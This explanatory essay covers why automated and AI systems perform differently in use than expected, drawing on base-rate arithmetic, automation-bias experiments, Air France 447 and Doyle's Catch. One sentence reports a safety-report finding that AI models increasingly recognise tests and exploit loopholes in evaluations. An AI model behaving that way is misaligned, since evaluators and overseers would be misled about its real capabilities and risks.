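# Expected and Practical Performance of Automation, and How AI Has Changed the Gap

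## What expected and practical performance mean

Automation is a machine or program doing work that a person did or could do. Autopilots, spam filters and chatbots that answer customers' questions are examples. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, uses a slightly narrower definition that covers only functions a human formerly carried out. The wider definition suits AI better because many AI systems do work that people could have done but never did at such a scale, such as reading every message on a large network.

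Older automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote, whereas a machine-learned model gets its behaviour from examples, without anyone writing down the resulting rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer releases for many uses rather than one stated task. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. A model is only part of the system a person uses. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, to reach a goal. Usage of "agent" varies, and the European Commission notes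 that "AI agent" has no legal definition.

Automated systems often achieve less in use than people expect, and sometimes they achieve more. Expected performance is what a system should achieve according to its specification, tests, demonstrations, sellers or users. Practical performance is what the system achieves in use, together with the people and organisation around it. The performance gap is the difference between the two.

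### Three kinds of expectation

A gap has a size only once someone has named the expectation and the use. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews a randomised trial that makes this plain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers forecast that AI tools would cut their working time by 24%. The tools lengthened it by 19%, which makes a gap of 43 percentage points. Machine-learning experts had forecast a cut of 38%, and against their forecast the gap is 57 points. The tools and the measured result are the same in both sums. (The tools dated from early 2025, so the figures are a guide to how one states a gap and not to how large it is today.)

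Expected performance can refer to three things, which people often confuse. In a specification, the designer states what the system must do and under what conditions. A test or demonstration shows what the system did on one set of cases. Buyers and users form their own beliefs about what the system will do in their setting, and they may base these on the specification, the test, an advertisement or very little.

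European Union consumer law distinguishes between the three. *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, which covers digital content and services, requires a product to have the functions described in the contract, match any trial version or preview the seller offered before the sale, and perform as a consumer may reasonably expect given public statements such as advertising. A product can therefore satisfy the contract and still fall short of its advertising. A consumer who expressly accepts a stated shortcoming, however, cannot bring a claim over it.

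The EU AI Act combines what the directive separates. *Article 3* defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. Extravagant claims in an advertisement therefore raise the standard that the system has to meet.

Test results need their own category here because they can be mistaken for evidence of performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. One of Lobentanzer's examples is a model that the health-software company Epic sells to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's performance is measured as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient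 with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63.

### One alarm in two settings

A gap can open even when the specification is correct and the test was fair. Suppose an alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it goes off for 90% of real cases and stays silent for 90% of harmless ones. Suppose too that both figures hold exactly wherever the alarm is installed. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases in each of two settings that differ only in how common real cases are.

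| Per 1,000 cases | Half are real | 1% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 10 |
| True alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 90% | about 8% |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 1 |
| Share of silences that are correct | 90% | 99.9% |

A buyer watches an alarm being tested on an even mix of real and false cases, and nine in ten of its alerts are true. If the buyer then installs it where only 1% of cases are real, one alert in twelve is true. The alarm still meets its specification but performs far worse than the buyer expected. The machine is unchanged, so the gap comes entirely from using it where real cases are rarer.

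The general formula, with *p* for the share of cases that are real (the base rate), is:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If an alarm goes off for 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones, each alarm multiplies the odds of a real case by nine. Even odds become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 9 to 99, which means about 8% of alarms are real. To make 90% of alarms real in the second setting at the same sensitivity, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because the alarm classifies 90% of cases correctly in both settings. In the second, a device that never rang would be 99% accurate.

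The alarm can still be useful at a base rate of 1%. If the condition is deadly and a second check takes few resources, twelve checks for each real case may be worthwhile. The gap measures how wrong the expectation was, so whether the system is worth having must be judged separately.

The mistake matters in practice because people adapt to false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, found that false alarms commonly lead operators to neglect automation. These alarms often occur because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The FAA standard therefore advises telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the event is rare.

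In 2024, New York City police tested AI-powered weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. Mayor Eric Adams had called them "a game-changer" and, as CBS News reported, predicted that every turnstile would eventually identify people carrying guns. According to *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* (ABC News, 2024), police made 2,749 scans in 30 days, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were true. The share would be lower if some of the knives were legal pocket tools, but police declined to say whether any were. Only about 4% of scans produced a false alarm, so the scanners had better specificity than the imaginary alarm above.

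Finding no guns is weaker evidence against the scanners than it seems from the headline, because there may have been no guns to find. The published figures also don't include a count of missed weapons, so nobody can calculate the scanners' sensitivity from them.

The manufacturer, Evolv, had also sold scanners to schools. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In one case from the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. A buyer needs to know both the miss rate and the false alarm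 rate because, at a given quality of detection, a school can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

### What it means for a system to work

It is hard to say whether an alarm "works" if it can satisfy its designer but disappoint its buyer. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of functionality in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and found each incomplete.

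The dictionary definition is fitness for a product's intended use. Raji and colleagues object that some intended uses are impossible. A product sold for an impossible use could be said to fail the definition, but that verdict would leave out the most useful fact about the product, which is that no repair can help. Another definition is that a product meets its vendor's performance claims, but a vendor can choose a specification too weak to solve the buyer's problem, as in the alarm example. The broadest definition, meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system, is so broad that it mixes questions of fairness and ethics with questions of performance.

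Measuring a gap against a named expectation avoids the need for a single definition. The drawback is that a system can have no gap and still be worthless if nobody expected much of it.

Raji and colleagues argue more broadly that regulators, scholars and even critics of AI tend to assume that deployed systems work, and then debate whether their use is fair or explainable. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines, only one of which explicitly called for assurance that AI fulfils public expectations. They had no satisfactory definition of a working system, so they classified the ways systems fail. The examples below are theirs.

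| Group | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a person's face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from records that reflect where police patrol and who reports |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that marked 97% of UK English-language tests as suspect in a hunt for cheats |
| | Implementation | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
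| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with what *not* to do |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police searching with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |
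| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, as sold to police |

The case of Amazon's Rekognition shows how a product's specification can differ from what its users believe about it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress against a database of mugshots at the product's default setting and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should accept only matches with a confidence of 95% or 99%. But Amazon's own marketing had used 80% or 85%, the advice to go higher was in manuals, and at least one police client did not know that the default needed changing. The ACLU's test could not show whether Rekognition would have performed well at 99%.

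Raji and colleagues built the taxonomy from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 that involved technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the technology's failure caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause, merged the tags over several rounds, and picked well-known cases from the press and the academic literature as illustrations. The categories overlap. For example, IBM's Watson, which hospitals tried for cancer care, appears as an example of both a practically impossible task and exaggerated claims about a product.

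This sample cannot yield a failure rate. The 283 cases are about a third of the repository, but the repository collects controversies, so it leaves out systems that worked without incident and failures that nobody noticed. Even the relative frequency of the categories would be hard to interpret, because reporters cover a wrongful arrest but not a scheduling tool that wastes ten minutes a day. Raji and colleagues open by stating that deployed AI systems "often do not work", but their cases establish only the weaker claim that such systems fail in many different ways.

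The cases also predate ChatGPT. By 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write functional software. It is therefore harder now to presume that AI products in general lack basic ability, though each product still needs to be checked in the particular use it is put to.

### Gaps, breakdowns, accidents and misuse

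A breakdown occurs when a part stops doing what it did before. The alarm had a large gap at a base rate of 1%, even though none of its parts had broken. Conversely, a machine that breaks down exactly as often as its specification allows has no gap against that specification.

An accident is an unintended event that does harm. Many gaps between expected and practical performance harm nobody. The programmers in METR's trial, for example, only lost some time. Harm can also occur without a gap. An alarm with a known sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one real case in ten, and a missed case may be fatal. This is one reason engineers treat reliability and safety as different properties.

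Deliberate misuse is also different, because it depends on the system working well for the person who misuses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks as malicious use, and fabricated information and flawed code as malfunctions. Its forerunner, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), likewise listed "product functionality issues" among the malfunctions. The word "misuse" causes some confusion because it has other meanings. Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean relying on automation too much. The EU AI Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. Both kinds can create a performance gap without anyone intending harm.

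People can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. Lobentanzer compares METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in which freelance programmers all wrote the same small web server. Those with the tool finished 56% faster, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%). Participants estimated their gain at about 35%. Lobentanzer attributes the difference from METR's result to task complexity. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and tools, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

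A system that exceeds expectations usually benefits its buyer, but is less welcome when the extra ability is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

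## The work that automation leaves to people

Practical performance depends on both the machine and the people around it, and automating a task changes what those people do. Buyers often overlook this and expect that if a machine does a task better than a person, handing the task over will improve the organisation's performance by the difference. This expectation relies on what researchers call the substitution assumption, that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. If the assumption is false, a forecast of what the organisation will achieve can be wrong even when it is based on a fair test of the machine.

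In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call it a myth that machines simply substitute for people. David Woods, a co-author, had argued against this assumption for years. They argue mainly that a machine's help changes the nature of a task as well as its speed. The owner of a household robot has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the chores. When several people work together, someone also has to know what the machine is doing and when it will finish.

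Organisations also usually put the saved time to use. Woods and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed a "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to work faster or take on more. The operator of a better machine may therefore have no more slack than before.

Bradshaw and colleagues rely on argument and earlier research and don't measure how often substitution fails. They accept that removing people can make sense in some manufacturing jobs. The assumption that machines can substitute for people is probably safest where a task is self-contained and nobody has to step in at short notice.

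### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what happens when someone has to step in to an automated process. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and she took most of her examples from process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer's own errors can then become a major source of trouble. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which nobody chose to suit a person. They are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

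Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has watched an automatic system for years may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, and people who learn about it only in a classroom may never properly acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

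An operator who takes over after an alarm also has no time to learn the state of the process beforehand. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The machine has usually failed because conditions are abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. Instead, they have had less practice because of the automation, and the emergency adds to their work.

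Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Drivers who supervise Tesla's Autopilot face a similar task. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct.

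If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an operator who never gets tired cannot check those decisions as they happen. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers thought inadequate.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. If a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, she thought the machine should do it. Otherwise, she suggested that operators control the process manually for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

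Bainbridge makes this argument in five pages and does not try to estimate how large each effect is. Some of the studies she cites favour automation. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concludes only that automating a process does not *necessarily* remove its difficulties.

### Work as imagined and work as done

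Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Reading the plant's documents would have given a false picture of how it ran at night.

Hollnagel uses "work as imagined" for what designers, managers and procedure writers assume people do. He uses "work as done" for what people do in practice, as they adapt to shortages of time, faulty equipment and cases that the procedure omits. A system's practical performance comes from work as done, although forecasts of it are usually based on work as imagined.

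Procedures can't cover every event, so the difference isn't always a sign of indiscipline. Bainbridge found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply intelligence. People's adaptations can keep a poorly designed system running, and the machine then gets credit for their work. Writing more rules may not remove the difference. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, the field's standard remedies, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

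### Terms for trouble with automation

The first four terms in the table come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper. The others are common in later research.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Use | An operator's choice to switch automation on or off |
| Misuse | Relying on automation too much |
| Disuse | Neglecting automation that would help |
| Abuse | Automating a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result |
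| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence |
| Loss of awareness out of the loop | Not knowing the current state of a process because a machine has been controlling it |
| Automation surprise | Behaviour by the machine that its operator did not expect or cannot explain |

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the problem to limited attention. They found that people skip checks most when they have a lot to think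 about, so laziness need not be the cause.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift.

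The aircraft had been cruising at about 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Correct speeds returned to every display within about a minute, but in that minute the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

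Flying the cruise on autopilot was ordinary use, but the autopilot's disconnection was an automation surprise. The cockpit screens listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of protections, but displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed.

By design, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, and it stopped when he raised the nose.

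Automation bias probably played a part too. The flight director is a pair of crossbars on the pilot's main display that show how to steer. The crossbars vanished and reappeared several times, and as the stall warning began they indicated that the nose should go up slightly. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot tried to follow them without checking them against anything else. It had to infer this because the flight recorder did not store the position of the crossbars on his display.

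The stall warning was also automated, and the crew did not act on it. Crews in earlier incidents had often thought the warning was false, and two short bursts at the start of the emergency may have encouraged the same belief here. If the pilots heard the warning and disbelieved it, this was disuse. But another alarm had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds, so they may not have recognised the stall warning. The same pilot may have trusted one automatic signal too much and another too little at the same moment, and advice to rely less on automation would not have helped him decide which to believe.

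Loss of awareness fits less obviously. The pilots called out the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds, so they were paying attention, but they did not understand how quickly the aircraft would lose speed in a climb at that altitude. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge wrote about skills that fade, but these pilots had little chance to acquire the skill, which is closer to the concern about later generations.

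It is harder to judge whether anyone committed "abuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the term concerns how much care designers and managers took. The BEA questioned whether the crossbars should have reappeared by themselves, and found that regulators had no defined method for checking that a training programme was adequate. But a procedure for this failure existed, and Air France had begun replacing the probes two days before the accident.

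The procedure depended on work as imagined, in which pilots would steady the aircraft, recognise the failure and then apply the right steps. Crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly not applied it, but because none of them had strayed far from their flight path, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. The good outcomes had hidden that crews were not working as the safety case assumed.

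### The aviation safety record

Flying became far safer as cockpits became more automated. This is an objection to the argument that automation leaves people with harder work and less practice, which should have made flying more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first period.

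These figures are strong evidence against the claim that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Bainbridge's claim is narrower. An autopilot can prevent many ordinary errors and still leave pilots less ready for a rare emergency, and total deaths will fall if the first effect is larger.

The trend also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Some surely did, since automatic warnings alert crews who would otherwise fly into the ground. But engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and the industry kept redesigning training, displays and procedures around the automation. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider a cockpit display of the wings' angle to the air and to review how flight directors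 work. US and European regulators have since required airline pilots to train in stall recovery.

Aviation shows that automation can be very safe when an industry investigates failures and changes the work around it. It is weak evidence for what will happen when an organisation installs a machine and changes nothing else.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Hospitals are giving nurses and doctors AI predictions to use in their work. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond when such predictions vary in quality. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025) and described it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

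Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. The participants were 450 nursing students and only 12 licensed nurses, though accounts of the study tend to refer to "nurses". Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

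Participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that participants no longer told the two apart, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies. The AI's notes made little difference when its percentage prediction was also on the screen.

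Morey and colleagues had reason to hope for better results, because the people and the algorithm had different strengths. Participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they also got those cases wrong when they saw its incorrect prediction.

Both sets of figures come from the extremes, so neither is the average effect of the tool. If every prediction were either of the best kind or of the worst, the tool would do more harm than good, on this measure, once the worst kind made up somewhere between 31% and 41% of predictions. A useful product should be misleading much less often than that. However, the calculation counts every error equally, and a missed emergency can do far more harm than a false worry. The study also measured ratings of old cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient.

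### How often people follow wrong advice

Other experiments have found the same effect in specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and showed ten correct ones first to establish trust, so the figures may overstate the effect of a real product.

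Studies from 2026 disagree about how much harm to expect. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, to accept or reject AI recommendations about fictional patients. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

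*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in only 0.2% of observations.

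Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the AI was wrong. The share of decisions that automation bias spoils equals how often the advice is wrong multiplied by how often people follow wrong advice. The table lists these two rates separately.

| Study | Wrong advice followed, out of the chances to follow it | As a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 374 of 748 (50%) | 26% |
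| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 48 (35%) | 2.3% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 12 of 120 (10%) | 0.2% |

The last column varies more than a hundredfold, while the middle one varies only fivefold. Choudhury and colleagues deliberately made 11 of every 21 recommendations wrong, whereas the lung model was wrong in about 2% of cases. The rows are not strictly comparable. For the dermatologists, the 48 chances include only cases in which the physician had first answered correctly, and the lung figure assumes that all 12 harmful cases were among the 120 wrong predictions. Even so, a low rate of harm in a trial may mean that the model was seldom wrong, and the rate would rise if the same people used the model on cases it handled less well.

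Physicians in the dermatology study also gave up correct answers more often when they thought that a source supported the AI's wrong answer. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were distinguishing good advice from bad, though imperfectly, and were not deferring blindly.

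In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, which fits poorly with limited attention as the explanation, although their errors became larger under pressure.

One remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when shown inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy rose only to 55%, and clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance, which would be an error of omission.

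Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a better result than the machine would achieve alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Bainbridge's question about how a person can supervise a better decision-maker therefore applies to diagnosis as well as to control rooms.

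These experiments mostly measured single judgements, often on invented or historical cases. Evidence from working hospitals can be more encouraging. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports on CONCERN, an early-warning system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping. Patients it monitored had hospital stays more than half a day shorter on average and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. These results include any harm from wrong warnings, so the system helped overall on these outcomes.

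## Demonstrations and the conditions they leave out

An engineer who demonstrates a machine chooses the task, the place and the moment. These choices usually leave out bad weather, worn parts and people who behave unexpectedly, much as the experiment on nurses left out the patient in the bed. Even an honest demonstration can therefore give a buyer a poor idea of how the machine will perform elsewhere.

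### Doyle's Catch

David Alderson and the control theorist John Doyle observed in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010) that simulation and rapid prototyping had become good enough for engineers to demonstrate almost anything if they made the conditions ideal enough. They thought engineers were much better at building and deploying networked devices than at predicting how the devices would behave together in the real world.

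In 2016 David Woods, the critic of the substitution assumption, named this observation Doyle's Catch. He added that real-world conditions are rarely ideal, so a system must be robust enough to close the gap between the demonstration and real-world use.

A property of a system is robust, as Alderson and Doyle define the term, if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. A delivery robot's ability to stay upright may be robust to gravel but not to ice, so calling the robot robust means little without a named property and disturbance. Reliability, on this definition, is robustness to component failure.

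The argument has four premises, and three of them are empirical.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Engineers can demonstrate almost any function under ideal enough conditions | Empirical, and dependent on the tools of the day |
| Conditions in use differ from conditions in the demonstration | Empirical, and different for each site |
| A system keeps working in use only if it is robust to those differences | True by the definition of robustness |
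| Robustness accounts for most of a system's complexity | Empirical |

Alderson and Doyle support the claim about complexity with examples, not measurements. A building in a computer game needs only a layout and an appearance. A real building with the same layout also needs a structure that bears loads, a roof that keeps out water, insulation, and systems for power, waste and heating. They conclude that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes a small fraction of the complexity of the finished system. This is plausible, but complexity is not the same as time or money, so a buyer cannot use Doyle's Catch to work out how many years separate a demonstration from a product.

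Sometimes a robot works under the same conditions in use as in its demonstration. A factory can fence off the robot, fix the lighting and deliver every part in the same position, and a demonstration under those conditions is then a good guide to how the robot will perform in use.

Simulation can also predict performance very well. Boeing relied heavily on it to design the 777 airliner, which had flown for more than a decade without a fatality when Alderson and Doyle wrote. Boeing's engineers knew every part and connection before assembly, whereas nobody can list everything that will connect to the internet, because it accepts any device that follows its protocols. The Mars rovers were harder to test than the 777 because engineers could test the components but never the whole system under Martian conditions. An incompletely tested system can perform better or worse than expected. The rovers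 exceeded all expectations, while software faults destroyed other Mars missions.

Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, mocked a promise he had heard for decades: "A little more technology will be enough, this time." The promise sometimes comes true, but a more impressive demonstration is weak evidence for it if the conditions were as ideal as in earlier demonstrations.

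### Why added protection can create new weaknesses

Engineers make systems robust by adding backups, sensors and automatic controls, each of which can fail in its own way. Alderson and Doyle call the resulting systems "robust yet fragile". They think automatic controls are the main source of the fragility, because a control that keeps a system steady in normal conditions can do great damage if it fails or an attacker takes it over.

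The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried a primary computer and a backup. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the backup and, moments later, the primary, and the rocket was lost. A backup computer protects against random hardware faults, which seldom strike both machines at once, but not against an error in software that both machines run. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and the new rocket did not need it at that stage of the flight.

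In control theory, a trade-off of this kind is a theorem. Let *S*(*f*) be the size of a disturbance at frequency *f* with a controller running, divided by its size without the controller. The controller helps where *S* is below 1 and makes matters worse where *S* is above 1. For linear feedback systems whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies, Bode's integral formula implies:

∫₀^∞ ln *S*(*f*) d*f* ≥ 0

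The logarithm is negative where the controller helps, so it must be positive somewhere else. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size across a band 1 hertz wide. The logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so amplification at other frequencies must contribute at least +2.3. Amplifying disturbances by about 26% across a band 10 hertz wide would be enough. A good designer puts the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare, so the design works well until one of those rare disturbances occurs.

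No such theorem covers rockets, hospitals or software in general. Alderson and Doyle hope for a unified theory and admit that much of the work remains. Outside feedback control, their claim that protection creates new fragility is a generalisation from cases. Protection can still be worthwhile, as aviation's safety record suggests.

They also describe a spiral in which engineers respond to a weakness by adding complexity, the improved system makes new uses possible, and those uses expose it to disturbances nobody had designed for.

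### Brittle and literal-minded machines

A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply when conditions move slightly outside those it was built for. A brittle driving aid might follow clear lane markings for hours, then veer off where snow covers a few metres of them. An ordinary human driver would slow down and do only a little worse.

Literal-minded automation, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950, is one cause of brittleness. A literal-minded system takes actions that would be correct if its model matched the world, but it cannot detect when the two differ. For example, a thermostat on a sunny wall reads 25°C and turns off the heating in a house where the air is at 15°C. Replacing the thermostat with a new one would not help, because every part of it works.

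Sidney Dekker and Woods describe the dangerous form of this behaviour as "wrong, strong and silent". Each word refers to a separate condition:

- **Wrong** means that the action suits the system's model and not the real situation.
- **Strong** means that the system has the authority to act on its own. In aircraft, designers often grant this authority years before the flight, and the pilots have no say in it.
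- **Silent** means that people cannot easily see what the system is doing, why it is doing it or what it will do next. A cockpit full of lights and alarms can still be silent in this sense.

The thermostat is wrong and silent but weak, so the worst result is a cold house. The crossbars that may have misled the pilot of Air France 447 could not move the aircraft themselves. Designers can work on each condition separately, by checking the system's inputs, limiting its authority or showing people what it is doing. Dekker and Woods would add a way for people to redirect the machine, because seeing an error helps little if they cannot stop it.

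### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose pointed too high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, according to Creedy (2019) in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

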